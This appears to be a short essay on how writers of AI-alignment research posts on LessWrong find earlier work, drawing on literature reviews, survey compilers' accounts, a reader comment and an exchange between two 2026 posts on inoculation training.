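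For an author writing about AI takeover, the most useful page in either search is a long post that a group of researchers wrote in 2022. It didn't come from a tag page or the Annual Review, and it is as dated as one would expect. LessWrong's voters didn't rank it, though its companion post came 134th.

### What authors say they consulted

The best evidence that authors use such pages is what they write about their sources. The literature review says it borrowed from the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, wherever the newsletter had summarised a work. It also links to other people's overviews of threat models. Larsen and Lifland listed earlier overviews, and the shallow review's compilers searched LessWrong's "AI" tag. All these people were compiling surveys, so they had more reason than most authors to look for existing lists, and their accounts are little evidence of what someone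 with a single new result does.

Researchers seem to read the surveys that include them. In a comment on the 2024 review by technicalities and colleagues, one researcher pointed out that the previous edition had listed his work and this one didn't. He linked to a new summary of his plans, and the compilers restored the missing section. This shows that he looked for his own entry, but not that he used the survey to find other people's work.

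*Inoculate Everything*, a 2026 post, proposed telling a model about the context of everything it generates in training. A few days later the Center on Long-Term Risk released *Don't Inoculate Everything*, whose title seems to contradict the post's. The following week, the post's author wrote a second post comparing the two, much as a related-work section would. He argued that several of the core ideas were similar and described what the Center's paper added. He doesn't say how he came across the paper, and no survey could have listed it so soon.

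Nobody appears to have published a survey asking forum authors where they looked for earlier work before posting. The closest evidence is the 2022 survey of 22 researchers, which asked about tools and reading habits. LessWrong could learn more by asking a few hundred people, as they publish research posts, how they found the earlier works they link to.
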